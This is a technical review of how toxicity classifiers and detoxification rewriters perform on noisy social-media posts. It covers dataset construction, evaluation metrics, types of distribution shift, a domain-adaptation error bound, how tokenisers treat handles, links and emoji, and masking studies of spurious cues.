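# How safety classifiers and text rewriters generalise to noisy social-media posts

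## The systems, the text they meet and how they are scored

Social media platforms, comment sections and online games receive far more text than human moderators can read, so they use software to find abuse. The usual tool is a safety classifier, a model that scores text for harms such as toxicity or hate. The platform can then flag the text, remove it or send it to a person for review. Rewriters, also called detoxification models, are less common. They are designed to remove toxicity from a text while keeping its meaning.

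Researchers mostly build safety classifiers and text rewriters from selected, balanced and cleaned datasets. Live posts contain links, user handles and emoji, few of them are harmful, and the platform may have its own definition of harm. Any such difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on is a distribution shift, and models that did well on their own test data often do worse after one. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) trace cross-dataset testing of hate speech models back to 2018.

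### Classifiers and rewriters

Suppose someone posts "Only a clown would park like that". A classifier gives the post a score between 0 and 1, say 0.74. The platform sets a threshold, perhaps 0.7, and acts on any post that scores above it. A plugin for the forum software Discourse prompts users to confirm that they want to post when the score is high. Bluesky's default moderation service attaches labels such as "rude" or "intolerant" to posts, and each label has a default action. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) lists three of these actions: "hide" takes the post out of feeds, "warn" puts a notice in front of it, and "ignore" only shows a badge. A wrong label therefore affects the author much more if its action is "hide" than if it is "ignore".

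Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has been the standard classifier in research for most of the past decade. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". The service receives only a short text, without information about its author, its target or earlier messages. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set that was half toxic and half not. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that four in five posts with that score on a real platform are toxic. Jigsaw will shut down the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

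A guard model is a safety classifier, often a language model, that developers build mainly to screen the inputs and outputs of AI systems. It takes in text and returns a verdict, and a platform can also use one on ordinary posts.

A rewriter given "This idiotic update ate my photos" might return "This update deleted my photos". Roblox, a gaming platform, has used such a system in its text chat since March 2026. Its filters used to replace forbidden language with a row of hash signs. Now, according to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), other players might see "Hurry tf up!" as "Hurry up!", with a notice that the software has changed the message. The company began with profanity, which is easier to rewrite because a sentence usually keeps its meaning without the swear word. "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" is harder because the content is itself the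 insult. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues use this example in *ParaDetox* (2022), and they preferred to leave such sentences out of their data.

### The data they learn from

Harmful text is rare, which affects how nearly every dataset is built. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowd workers label a random sample of 37,611 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and only 0.9% were personal attacks. To give a classifier more attacks to learn from, they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, written around the time of the block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, which brought the rate in the combined dataset to 11.7%, about thirteen times the rate in the random sample.

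Other datasets come from the comment sections of news sites; Yin and Zubiaga list ones from Fox News and the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail. Researchers have commonly collected tweets by searching for bad words. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected tweets containing terms from a lexicon on Hatebase, a website where internet users list terms they consider hate speech. Crowd workers judged 5% of the resulting 24,802 tweets to be hate speech, 76% to be offensive but not hate speech, and about 17% to be neither. The sample therefore has a much higher share of offensive tweets than an ordinary timeline, and it excludes hateful tweets that used none of the listed terms.

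Rewriters can learn from parallel data, which pairs each toxic sentence with a civil version of it. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so Logacheva and colleagues paid crowd workers to write them. They took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Wikipedia comments, Reddit and Twitter, asked workers to remove the offence and keep the meaning, and had other workers check the results. This produced at least one acceptable rewrite for 12,610 of the 21,000 sentences. The original sentences had to be 5 to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and an existing classifier had to label them toxic with more than 80% confidence, so the collection leans towards short and obvious cases. Without being asked, the workers also corrected capitals, punctuation and typing errors, and replaced slang with more standard language. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns to make some of these changes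 too.

The Reddit and Twitter sentences came from an earlier dataset. For *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018), Cicero Nogueira dos Santos, Igor Melnyk and Inkit Padhi kept only texts of 2 to 15 words. In their own experiments, they also replaced every word that occurred fewer than 20 times in the Twitter data with a placeholder, which would remove nearly any link.

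Cleaning rules vary, but studies of tweets in neighbouring fields suggest what is common. *Evolving linguistic divergence on polarizing social media* (2023) deleted links and user names because they "do not reliably contain lexical or semantic information", lower-cased all text and stripped skin tone and gender from emoji. *Tweet Emotion Dynamics* (2022) went further and discarded every tweet with a link, picture or video, along with any tweet under three tokens. *Structural invariants in individuals language use* (2021) shows what cleaning can remove. One of its example tweets reports that the Patriots, an American football team, say they no longer spy, and that their opponents, the Eagles, "weren't taking any chances". Cleaning reduces the tweet to six words: spy, anymore, chance, run, fake, practice. It removes every negation and both team names, which the tweet gave as handles. Hashtags,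 links and emoji together made up between 18% and 29% of the tokens in that study's two groups of random users.

All of this is sensible for counting vocabulary but less obviously so for judging insults, and not all abuse researchers have done it. Davidson and colleagues lower-cased their tweets and cut words to their stems, but they gave their classifier the numbers of hashtags, mentions, retweets and links as separate features.

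### Links, handles and emoji in posts

Platform noise here means the links, handles, emoji, hashtags, retweet markers and irregular spelling that fill posts and are rare in cleaned datasets. These features are noise from a modeller's point of view, but *Storywrangler* (2020), a tool that counts phrases on Twitter, kept handles, hashtags and emoji because they are integral to social media, though irrelevant for books.

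Retweet markers, handles, links and emoji are also common. For *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023), Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues collected all 375 million tweets from one day in September 2022. Half were retweets and 24% were replies, which usually carry a retweet marker or a handle. Only 21% referred to no other tweet. *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* (2017) reports that close to half of the tweets in a live stream contained a link. Emojipedia's *Emoji Use At All-Time High* (2021) reports emoji in 20.69% of tweets by 2021, up from one in ten in 2014. These figures predate Twitter's sale and renaming, and other sites differ. *FinMoji* (2026) reports emoji in about 15% of 18.5 million posts on StockTwits, a network for investors.

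A link points to content that a text model cannot see. "Look what these people did" means one thing above a news story about volunteers and another above a story about a crime. Often the address doesn't show what the content is either. *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (2024) reports that link shorteners such as bit.ly and Twitter's own t.co were among the most shared domains on Bluesky around its public opening, and in Twitter's data photos and videos also appear as links. In *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations*, Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017) excluded tweets with links from the pretraining data for DeepMoji, a model that learned about emotion by predicting which emoji a tweet had contained. They hypothesise, but do not test, that the linked content probably matters for understanding the emotion in the tweet, which would make the emoji a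 less reliable label for the words alone. Their benchmark datasets did contain links, and there they replaced every link with one special token, as they did with every handle. Replacing or removing noisy elements before the model reads the text is called normalisation.

*Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) distinguishes handles that call a user's attention to a post from handles that show the post is about that user. Deleting the handle from "@dana you are hopeless", where it marks the person addressed, leaves the insult intact, but deleting it from "@dana is hopeless" leaves a fragment, because there it is the subject of the sentence. Being addressed matters particularly for abuse. Singh and colleagues found that 96% of the posts Bluesky's service labelled "rude" in 2025 were replies. Handles can also contain meaningful words. Two in the tweets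 that Davidson and colleagues quote contain the words "racist" and "fascist", which don't reliably indicate what the message that follows is like.

Emoji affect the meaning of a post in several ways. A knife after "see you at the match" adds a threat. A row of laughing faces can turn an insult between friends into a joke, and a clown after "great work" turns praise into mockery. In "you absolute" followed by a picture of a donkey, the emoji is the noun. Felbo and colleagues note that a positive emoji may clarify an ambiguous sentence or accompany an otherwise negative one. The *FinMoji* analysis adds that a single emoji might sum up the sentiment of a long post. Removing emoji can therefore destroy a post's meaning, and no general rule identifies the posts where removing them is harmless.

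Spelling is the least regular of these elements. People stretch words for emphasis, shorten them to save space and write in dialect, and some disguise offensive words to get past safety classifiers, as Yin and Zubiaga describe.

### Counting a classifier's errors

The table shows how a classifier handles 1,000 invented posts, 50 of them harmful, at four thresholds. At the last threshold, zero, it flags every post.

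| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, left alone | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 945 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 920 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.032 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 160 | 10 | 790 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.168 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 50 | 950 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.10 |

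Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, which is 30 out of 60 at a threshold of 0.7. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, 30 out of 50 at the same threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, 30 out of 950. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either is low. Accuracy is close to useless here because the classifier gets 950 of the 1,000 posts right at 0.7, and so would a program that never flagged anything.

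Precision also depends on how common harmful text is. If half the test set were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 0.95 instead of 0.50.

Average precision does not depend on choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls, computed by multiplying each gain in recall by the precision at that step and adding the results. The table gives 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05, or about 0.43. (A real calculation takes a step at every distinct score.) Random guessing would get about 0.05, the share of harmful posts, so average precision suits rare classes. Many papers instead report AUC, the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. Random guessing gets an AUC of 0.5 however rare harmful posts are, and a high AUC can go with poor precision when harmless posts vastly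 outnumber harmful ones.

When a model sorts texts into several classes, an average score can hide poor performance on the class that matters. Davidson and colleagues' best model had an overall F1 of 0.90, but for hate speech its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. Macro-averaged F1 reduces this risk by giving each class equal weight, whatever its size.

### Scoring a rewriter

A rewrite has no single right answer to count against, so researchers score it on three properties, each from 0 to 1. STA (style transfer accuracy) measures whether the output is non-toxic, SIM whether it means the same as the input, and FL whether it is fluent. The joint score J multiplies the three for each text and averages over all n texts, where x is the toxic input and y the rewrite:

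$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{STA}(y_i)\cdot \mathrm{SIM}(x_i, y_i)\cdot \mathrm{FL}(y_i)$$

*Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021) explains that J multiplies the three scores because the goals they measure conflict. In the ParaDetox tests, a program that copied its input unchanged scored 1.0 for SIM and 0.91 for FL, but only 0.02 for both STA and J. Deleting swear words kept SIM at 0.93 but reduced fluency, giving a J of 0.46. A language model trained on the ParaDetox pairs reached a J of 0.68, slightly above the 0.66 for the human rewrites.

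Each component of J comes from a separate model. Logacheva and colleagues took STA from a toxicity classifier and FL from a classifier of grammatical acceptability. For SIM, they used a third model to turn the input and output into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and took the cosine of the angle between them. Any mistake these models make affects J, and on noisy posts they are subject to the same shift as the rewriter. Even on the cleaned ParaDetox sentences, J hardly correlated with the joint score from human judges.

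The way J is calculated has also changed over the years. *MultiParaDetox* (2024), which extends the method to more languages, measures fluency by how predictable the output is to a language model. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) instead uses character overlap with a human rewrite, the only component measure here that needs no model. In the 2025 shared task (a public competition on common data) described in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), a translation-quality model called xCOMET scored fluency, and the similarity score gave 60% of its weight to closeness to a human rewrite and 40% to closeness to the input. The same J score therefore measures different things in different papers, but the components are still informative within a single set-up. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) compares the human ParaDetox pairs with 19,726 pairs written by a language model. Training the same rewriter on the machine-written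 pairs instead of the human ones raised its non-toxicity score slightly, to 0.98, but lowered its similarity to the original from 0.85 to 0.70.

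## Kinds of shift and how tokenisation treats platform text

Probability notation helps to separate the ways in which live posts can differ from training data. Let x be a text and y its label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of drawing a particular text with a particular label from some source, such as a dataset or a day of posts. It factors in two ways:

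$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

In the first version, p(x) describes which texts occur, and p(y | x) is the chance that a given text counts as harmful. In the second, p(y) describes how common harmful texts are, and p(x | y) describes what harmful and harmless texts look like.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers had several names for the same kind of shift and also reused names across different kinds. The paper proposes definitions in which one factor of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes while the other stays fixed.

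In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments might score posts full of handles and emoji, although moderators would still give any particular text the same label. Platform noise and new topics can both cause this shift, and topics may matter a great deal. In *TweetEval*, Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, to recognise hateful tweets about immigrants and women. Its macro-averaged F1 was 76.5 (out of 100) on validation tweets and 46.6 on test tweets. Both sets came from Twitter, and the researchers had removed links and anonymised handles in both. They attribute the fall mainly to a difference in topics, because the two sets date from different periods.

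In prevalence shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. This could happen if a forum bans its worst users and the share of harmful posts drops from 2% to 0.5%, but the remaining harmful posts look much like the old ones.

In concept shift, the same texts receive different labels. A forum for adults might allow swearing between friends that a children's game forbids. Language differences can have the same effect. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024) describes a Hausa greeting, meaning "How are you", that contains a string used as an antisemitic slur in the United States. A classifier trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to tweets with the greeting.

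The term "label shift" is best avoided. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses it for a change in p(y), whereas *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses it for what others call concept shift.

It can be hard to tell which shift has occurred. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for problems where the features determine the class, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and "prevalence shift" only where the class produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Moderation fits both descriptions, because the moderator's verdict depends on the text and abusive text results from the writer's wish to abuse someone.

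Whether a platform assumes covariate shift or prevalence shift affects what it would conclude from its own posts. Suppose half the training posts contain the word "clown", and that 80% of those are harmful, against 20% of the others. On the platform, only 26% of posts contain the word. Under covariate shift, 80% of posts with the word and 20% of those without it are still harmful, so about 36% of all posts are harmful (0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2). Under prevalence shift, 80% of harmful posts and 20% of harmless ones still contain the word, which is only possible if 10% of all posts are harmful (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26). Unlabelled posts fit both answers equally well, so someone has to label a sample to tell which is right. Tasche (2023) makes the general point that estimating the prevalence in new data is an ill-posed problem without further assumptions.

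Both factors can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered this rarer than the other shifts and impossible to solve, but it is probably the normal case in moderation. Moving a classifier from Wikipedia comments to Twitter changes the texts, how common harm is and usually how harm is defined, so we can't tell from a lower score which change was responsible.

### A bound on the error after a shift

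Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. Let h be a classifier from some family H, for example all the classifiers that one model can become with different weights. Its error ε is the share of texts that it labels wrongly, on the source data S it learned from or on the target data T. Then

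$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The first term on the right is the in-domain error. The second is half the divergence between the source and target distributions of texts. For any two classifiers in H, we can measure how often they disagree with each other on source texts and on target texts. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H could achieve.

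To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement rate on the target exceeds that on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

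The divergence reflects changes in the texts, while λ captures concept shift. If two platforms have identical posts but 10% of them have opposite labels on the two platforms, any classifier will get each of those posts wrong on one platform, so λ is at least 0.10 regardless of how much the classifier trains on the first platform's labels.

When the training data has been cleaned, the divergence term can make the bound useless. Suppose H contains one classifier that never flags anything and another that flags exactly the posts with a link. They never disagree on training data without links, but they disagree half the time on a platform where half the posts contain one. The divergence is therefore at least 1, and the bound allows an error of 50% or more. This is true even for a classifier that ignores links and loses no accuracy, because the divergence depends on the worst pair in H, not on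 the classifier in use.

Estimating the divergence from a sample brings another difficulty. With m unlabelled texts from each domain, the bound gains an extra term and holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family is. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory by classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using linear classifiers with a d of 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With m at 5,000 and δ at 0.05, the extra term is about 9.7, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million texts from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues say they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

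Ben-David and colleagues could not calculate the other terms exactly either. Finding the exact divergence is computationally intractable for their classifiers, so they trained a model to tell the two domains apart and used its success as an estimate. This gives a lower limit on the divergence, but the theorem requires an upper one. Even so, the estimated distance from book and DVD reviews to the target, clothing reviews, was well above 1/2. Calculating λ requires labelled target data, and with enough of that there would be no need to adapt a classifier. They treated λ as negligible for the reviews. Vocabulary differs widely between products, but they thought a single classifier that gives every positive and negative word the right weight would probably work well for all of them. This assumption is harder to make about harm, because platforms define it differently. *On Learning Invariant Representation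 for Domain Adaptation* (2019) calls the bound very conservative in many cases because of λ, and *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that it is loose because it takes the worst case over both classifiers in the pair.

The theory was still useful for comparing domains, since more distant products led to higher error in the Amazon experiments. But even this comparison could be misleading for cleaned and raw posts, because a model could tell them apart by looking for "http", and the resulting distance would have little to do with insults.

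Finally, the bound limits the overall error rate, which is as poor a guide as accuracy when harm is rare.

### What rarity alone does to precision

Prevalence shift, unlike the other two, has an effect that simple arithmetic can predict. If a classifier has recall r and false positive rate f, and a share π of posts is harmful, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table shows how a hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would perform on 100,000 posts at three prevalences of hate speech: 31%, the average that Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues cite for English hate speech datasets; 0.7%, the average across random samples of tweets in *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024); and 0.16%, from a random sample of Nigerian tweets in *NAIJAHATE*.

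| Share harmful | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 27,900 | 3,450 | 89% | 0.89 |
| 0.7% | 630 | 4,965 | 11% | 0.20 |
| 0.16% | 144 | 4,992 | 3% | 0.05 |

The wording of the harmful and harmless posts is the same in every row, and so are the classifier's decisions about them. Precision falls only because there are fewer harmful posts to find and more harmless posts to flag by mistake. Restoring 89% precision at a prevalence of 0.16%, with the same recall, would require reducing the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.018%.

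The scores also stop matching the probability that a post is harmful. Suppose that in the 31% dataset, 74% of posts with a score of 0.74 are harmful. If only 0.7% of posts were harmful and nothing else changed, about 4% of posts with that score would be harmful. The classifier would still rank posts in the same order, so AUC would stay the same.

The effect of prevalence has to be separated from the effect of noise. Suppose the classifier in the table reaches 89% precision on its own test data and 9% on a platform where 0.7% of posts are harmful. The lower prevalence alone would reduce precision to 11%, so only the last two percentage points need another explanation. Researchers can separate the effects by reporting recall and the false positive rate, neither of which depends on prevalence. They can also test noisy and cleaned versions of the same posts, which keeps prevalence fixed.

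The arithmetic is only right if harmless posts are equally easy to recognise in the dataset and on the platform, which is doubtful. A dataset built by searching for slurs contains many harmless posts that look hateful, whereas a random sample contains many about everyday subjects. That would reduce the false positive rate on the platform. But the random samples in *HATEDAY* contained between 2.5 and 19 times as many offensive posts as hateful ones, depending on the language, and a hate classifier can easily mistake offensive posts for hateful ones. The real fall in precision could therefore be smaller or larger than the table shows.

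### One post in three vocabularies

Noise can only affect a model through the tokens it receives. A tokeniser splits text into units from a fixed vocabulary and gives the model a number for each. A post that reads "@dana pack your bags", followed by a rocket emoji and a shortened t.co link, might be a hostile suggestion that Dana should leave the country or a friend's message about a holiday.

Many research classifiers build on BERT, which Google released in 2018. It has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens learned from general English text. Its tokeniser, which uses a method called WordPiece, splits the post at spaces and punctuation marks, then builds each word from the longest pieces it can find in the vocabulary. "Pack your bags" presents no difficulty. The handle splits after the @ sign. The link contains five punctuation marks and four runs of letters or digits, so it takes up at least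 nine tokens, probably more because its random code is not a word. If no pieces fit, the tokeniser substitutes a single "unknown" token. *Hatemoji* (2021), a study of emoji-based hate, reports that BERT does this with emoji by default, so a rocket, a knife and a heart would all become the same token.

Byte-level vocabularies avoid this. Computers store every character as one or more bytes, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 possible bytes can represent any text. It also has tokens for common longer sequences. *GPTF-8*, an article on tokenisers, explains that OpenAI's GPT models have worked this way since GPT-2, and that GPT-4o's 200,019 tokens therefore cover a character set with over a million possible entries. Rare characters take several tokens. The rocket emoji occupies four bytes and becomes three tokens in ChatGPT's vocabulary, according to *ChatGPT tokens and Unicode* (2025). In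 the range that contains most emoji, 3,404 characters have their own token, and the rest take two to four. The rocket remains distinct from the knife, but the model has to learn what its sequence of tokens means.

The remaining approach is to change the post before splitting it. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) did this for *BERTweet*, a language model trained on 850 million English tweets. They replaced every handle with @USER, every link with HTTPURL and every emoji with a text string for it, then built a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens from the result. These replacements preserve the fact that the example post addresses somebody and contains a link, but remove Dana's handle and the link's t.co address.

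| Vocabulary | Handle | Rocket emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (WordPiece) | @ sign, then pieces of the name | "Unknown" token | At least nine tokens |
| ChatGPT (byte-level) | Pieces, fewer if the name is common | Three tokens | Pieces |
| BERTweet (placeholders) | @USER | Text string for the emoji | HTTPURL |

Researchers disagree about whether to convert emoji to text. *BERTuit* (2022), which describes a model for Spanish tweets, also replaces handles and links with placeholders but keeps emoji, on the grounds that converting them would lose some of their meaning. Whichever rule a team chooses, it has to apply that rule in both training and deployment. If HTTPURL replaced every link during training but the deployed classifier receives raw links, the team has itself introduced a covariate shift.

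### How noise could cause errors

Lost symbols are the clearest case. If two posts differ only in their emoji, and the vocabulary has neither emoji, the model receives identical input and must give both posts the same score. This follows from how the tokeniser works, but the number of mistakes it causes is harder to establish. In *Hatemoji*, two BERT classifiers had F1 scores of only 0.64 and 0.61 on a test suite of emoji-based hate, and 0.27 and 0.32 on harder examples that people had written to fool classifiers. But one of the two was trained on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues, where only 7.4% of the hateful tweets (roughly a hundred) contain emoji, so it would have had few examples to learn from even with a better vocabulary. Byte-level models do not lose symbols in this way.

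Tokenisers split unusual words into more pieces than common ones. *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) argues that BERT's vocabulary therefore represents slurs, slang and creative misspellings poorly. Yin and Zubiaga cite a 2018 comparison of older models in which rare or unknown words appeared in 30% of the missed toxic texts from Wikipedia and 43% of those from Twitter. Those shares don't prove that the words caused the misses, since such words may be about as common in the texts the models caught.

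There is better evidence that splitting words up does limited damage. Barbieri and colleagues compared RoBERTa's ordinary byte-level tokeniser with one they had built from tweets. On the hate speech data, the ordinary tokeniser produced 38.6 pieces per tweet and the Twitter one 36.0, a 6.8% gap that was the largest across their seven tasks. The model with the Twitter tokeniser, trained only on tweets, scored 46.9 on the hate test, close to ordinary RoBERTa's 46.6. Training RoBERTa further on tweets with its original tokeniser raised the score to 52.3. Familiarity with tweets seems to have helped more than a tailored vocabulary, though the models also differed in how much text they had learned from. Nguyen and colleagues, who did not test hate speech, found that standardising spelling with dictionaries generally lowered scores slightly. BERTweet's F1 on irony, for instance, fell from 74.6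 to 74.3.

A long link might also dilute a short insult. In the example post, the link takes up at least nine BERT tokens and the message three words. In older classifiers that average the vectors of all the words, dilution follows directly from the averaging, since one insult makes up 25% of an average over four tokens but only 7% over fourteen. Models such as BERT learn how much weight to give each token and could learn to ignore links, so for them dilution is a conjecture. Truncation, where the tokeniser cuts off whatever exceeds the model's maximum length, is unlikely to matter much for tweets. BERTweet accepts up to 128 tokens, and the tweets it was trained on averaged 25, with each link already replaced by one placeholder. Truncation is more likely to matter for longer posts, particularly if the insult comes at the end.

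Noise can mislead a classifier as well as obscure the text. A spurious artifact is a token that correlates with a label in the training data but isn't a reason for it. Researchers have established this problem for identity terms. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example of toxicity classifiers that scored "I am a gay man" as highly toxic because "gay" often appeared in toxic comments. A handle or a link could become a false cue in the same way if it were more common in one class, but showing this requires a test that changes only that token.

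Missing context is a well-documented problem that has little to do with tokenisation. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues examined neutral tweets that hate classifiers had scored highly and found that a substantial share, usually replies, might have been hateful but could not be judged without context. One contained only a handle followed by a claim that illegal migrants "say it themselves". Human annotators had the same difficulty, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors may be correct guesses. However handles and links are treated, a classifier would still need the earlier message or the linked page as additional input.

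## Tests that isolate handles, links and emoji

Researchers have to examine handles, links and emoji separately to find out how much each contributes to a classifier's errors on live posts. Some have counted how often one of these elements occurs in hateful posts, which can only show a correlation. Others have masked the element, or written pairs of sentences that differ only in an emoji, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed.

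### Retweet markers and handles on Twitter

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, looked for tokens associated with hate on Reddit, Twitter, Gab (which presents itself as a free-speech network) and Stormfront (a white supremacist forum). They chose datasets whose creators had avoided searching for slurs. In each dataset, between 5% and 11% of the posts were hateful. They replaced every handle with "[user]" and every link with "[url]".

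To rank the tokens, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a token t and a class c, here the hateful class, PMI compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(t,c)=\log\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose 5% of tweets are hateful and 40% contain a retweet marker. If the two were unrelated, 2% of tweets would be hateful and contain the marker. If the real figure is 3%, the ratio of real to expected is 1.5, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.41. A PMI of zero means no association. Ramponi and Tonelli also reweighted the scores to emphasise the strongest associations and set negative scores to zero.

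On Twitter, the retweet marker "rt" ranked third among all tokens and "[user]" ranked fifth, both ahead of "idiot". Neither was in the top ten on the other three platforms. A BERT classifier that the researchers fine-tuned for this task labelled "RT [user]: I'm mad at this" as hateful. They attribute the mistake to spurious artifacts. The example is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it, because they don't report how the classifier labelled "I'm mad at this" alone, and "mad" is also on their list of spurious tokens.

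It's also unclear how spurious these two tokens are. A lot of abuse is addressed to someone, so a handle may be a weak but genuine clue to abuse on Twitter. PMI also scores each token separately. A retweet marker normally comes just before a handle, so one of the two could rank high because it often appears with the other.

Ramponi and Tonelli then tested what happens when a classifier cannot learn from spurious artifacts. They averaged each token's score across the four platforms, which moved "rt" down the ranking, and took the top 200 tokens. Two annotators marked which tokens could express hate and which referred to a minority group. The annotators agreed on 40 spurious identity tokens, such as "muslim", "gay" and "women", and 82 other spurious tokens, such as "streets", "yeah" and word endings.

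The researchers either deleted one of these groups from the training data or masked it by replacing each of its tokens with the same special token. They trained BERT on one platform at a time and tested it on all four, leaving the test posts unmasked. The table gives the average macro F1, out of 100, and the average false positive rate on posts that mention one of the spurious identity words.

| Change to training data | In-domain F1 | In-domain false positive rate | Out-of-domain F1 | Out-of-domain false positive rate |
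|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 17.4% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Identity words deleted | 72.0 | 13.3% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity words masked | 72.3 | 9.1% | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Other artifacts deleted | 72.7 | 18.0% | 63.9 | 25.6% |
| Other artifacts masked | 72.8 | 16.5% | 63.9 | 23.2% |

Masking the identity words halved the out-of-domain false positive rate but lowered F1 by two points. The largest change was for a classifier trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront posts. Its false positive rate fell from 40.2% to 11.6%, and its F1 fell from 67.7 to 63.1. Some drop in F1 is to be expected, because Ramponi and Tonelli define hate speech as targeting protected groups, so the words for those groups are somewhat predictive of it on every platform. They argue that the lower score is a more realistic measure of what a fairer classifier can do.

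Masking the other 82 tokens made almost no difference to F1. The unmodified classifier scored nearly ten points lower on other platforms than on its own, and these tokens seem to explain very little of the drop, although the classifier may have used similar cues in the remaining tokens. "Rt" and "[user]" are on neither list, so the experiment did not test them.

### Masking the @ sign

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, tested one part of a handle, the "@" sign. They call a feature an artifact if it correlates with the label in the distribution the training data came from but not in an ideal distribution that represents the real task. They suggest imagining the ideal distribution as a random sample of the posts the classifier will actually be used on, labelled by well-trained experts. By this definition, "@" is an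 artifact only if people are no more likely to use it in toxic tweets than in other tweets when the tweets are sampled fairly.

They trained a BERT classifier on 5,000 of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected, then used two methods to find the tokens behind its mistakes. The first used gradients to estimate how strongly each token in a misclassified tweet affected the output. The second found the training tweets that most influenced the mistaken prediction, then the tokens in those tweets that accounted for the influence. Among tokens outside a hate speech lexicon, the second method ranked "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is" highest. The first also picked out "@", along with "you", "the" and several punctuation marks.

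To check these results, the researchers replaced each token with a mask and counted how many predictions changed.

| Masked token | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| "white" | 33.3% |
| "you" | 13.6% |
| "the" | 12.7% |
| "is" | 12.5% |
| ":" | 11.1% |
| "@" | 10.5% |
| "!" | 7.6% |
| "&" | 7.1% |
| "trash" | 5.0% |
| A random token | 1.8% |

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the token and the prediction changed with it. Masking "@" changed about six times as many predictions as masking a random token, so the classifier did use it. But masking "the" or "is" had a slightly larger effect, so "@" was not unusual. The table also doesn't show how many of the changed predictions were corrections. BERT's tokeniser splits a handle after the @ sign, so masking the sign presumably left the user's name in place, and the test provides little evidence about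 whole handles.

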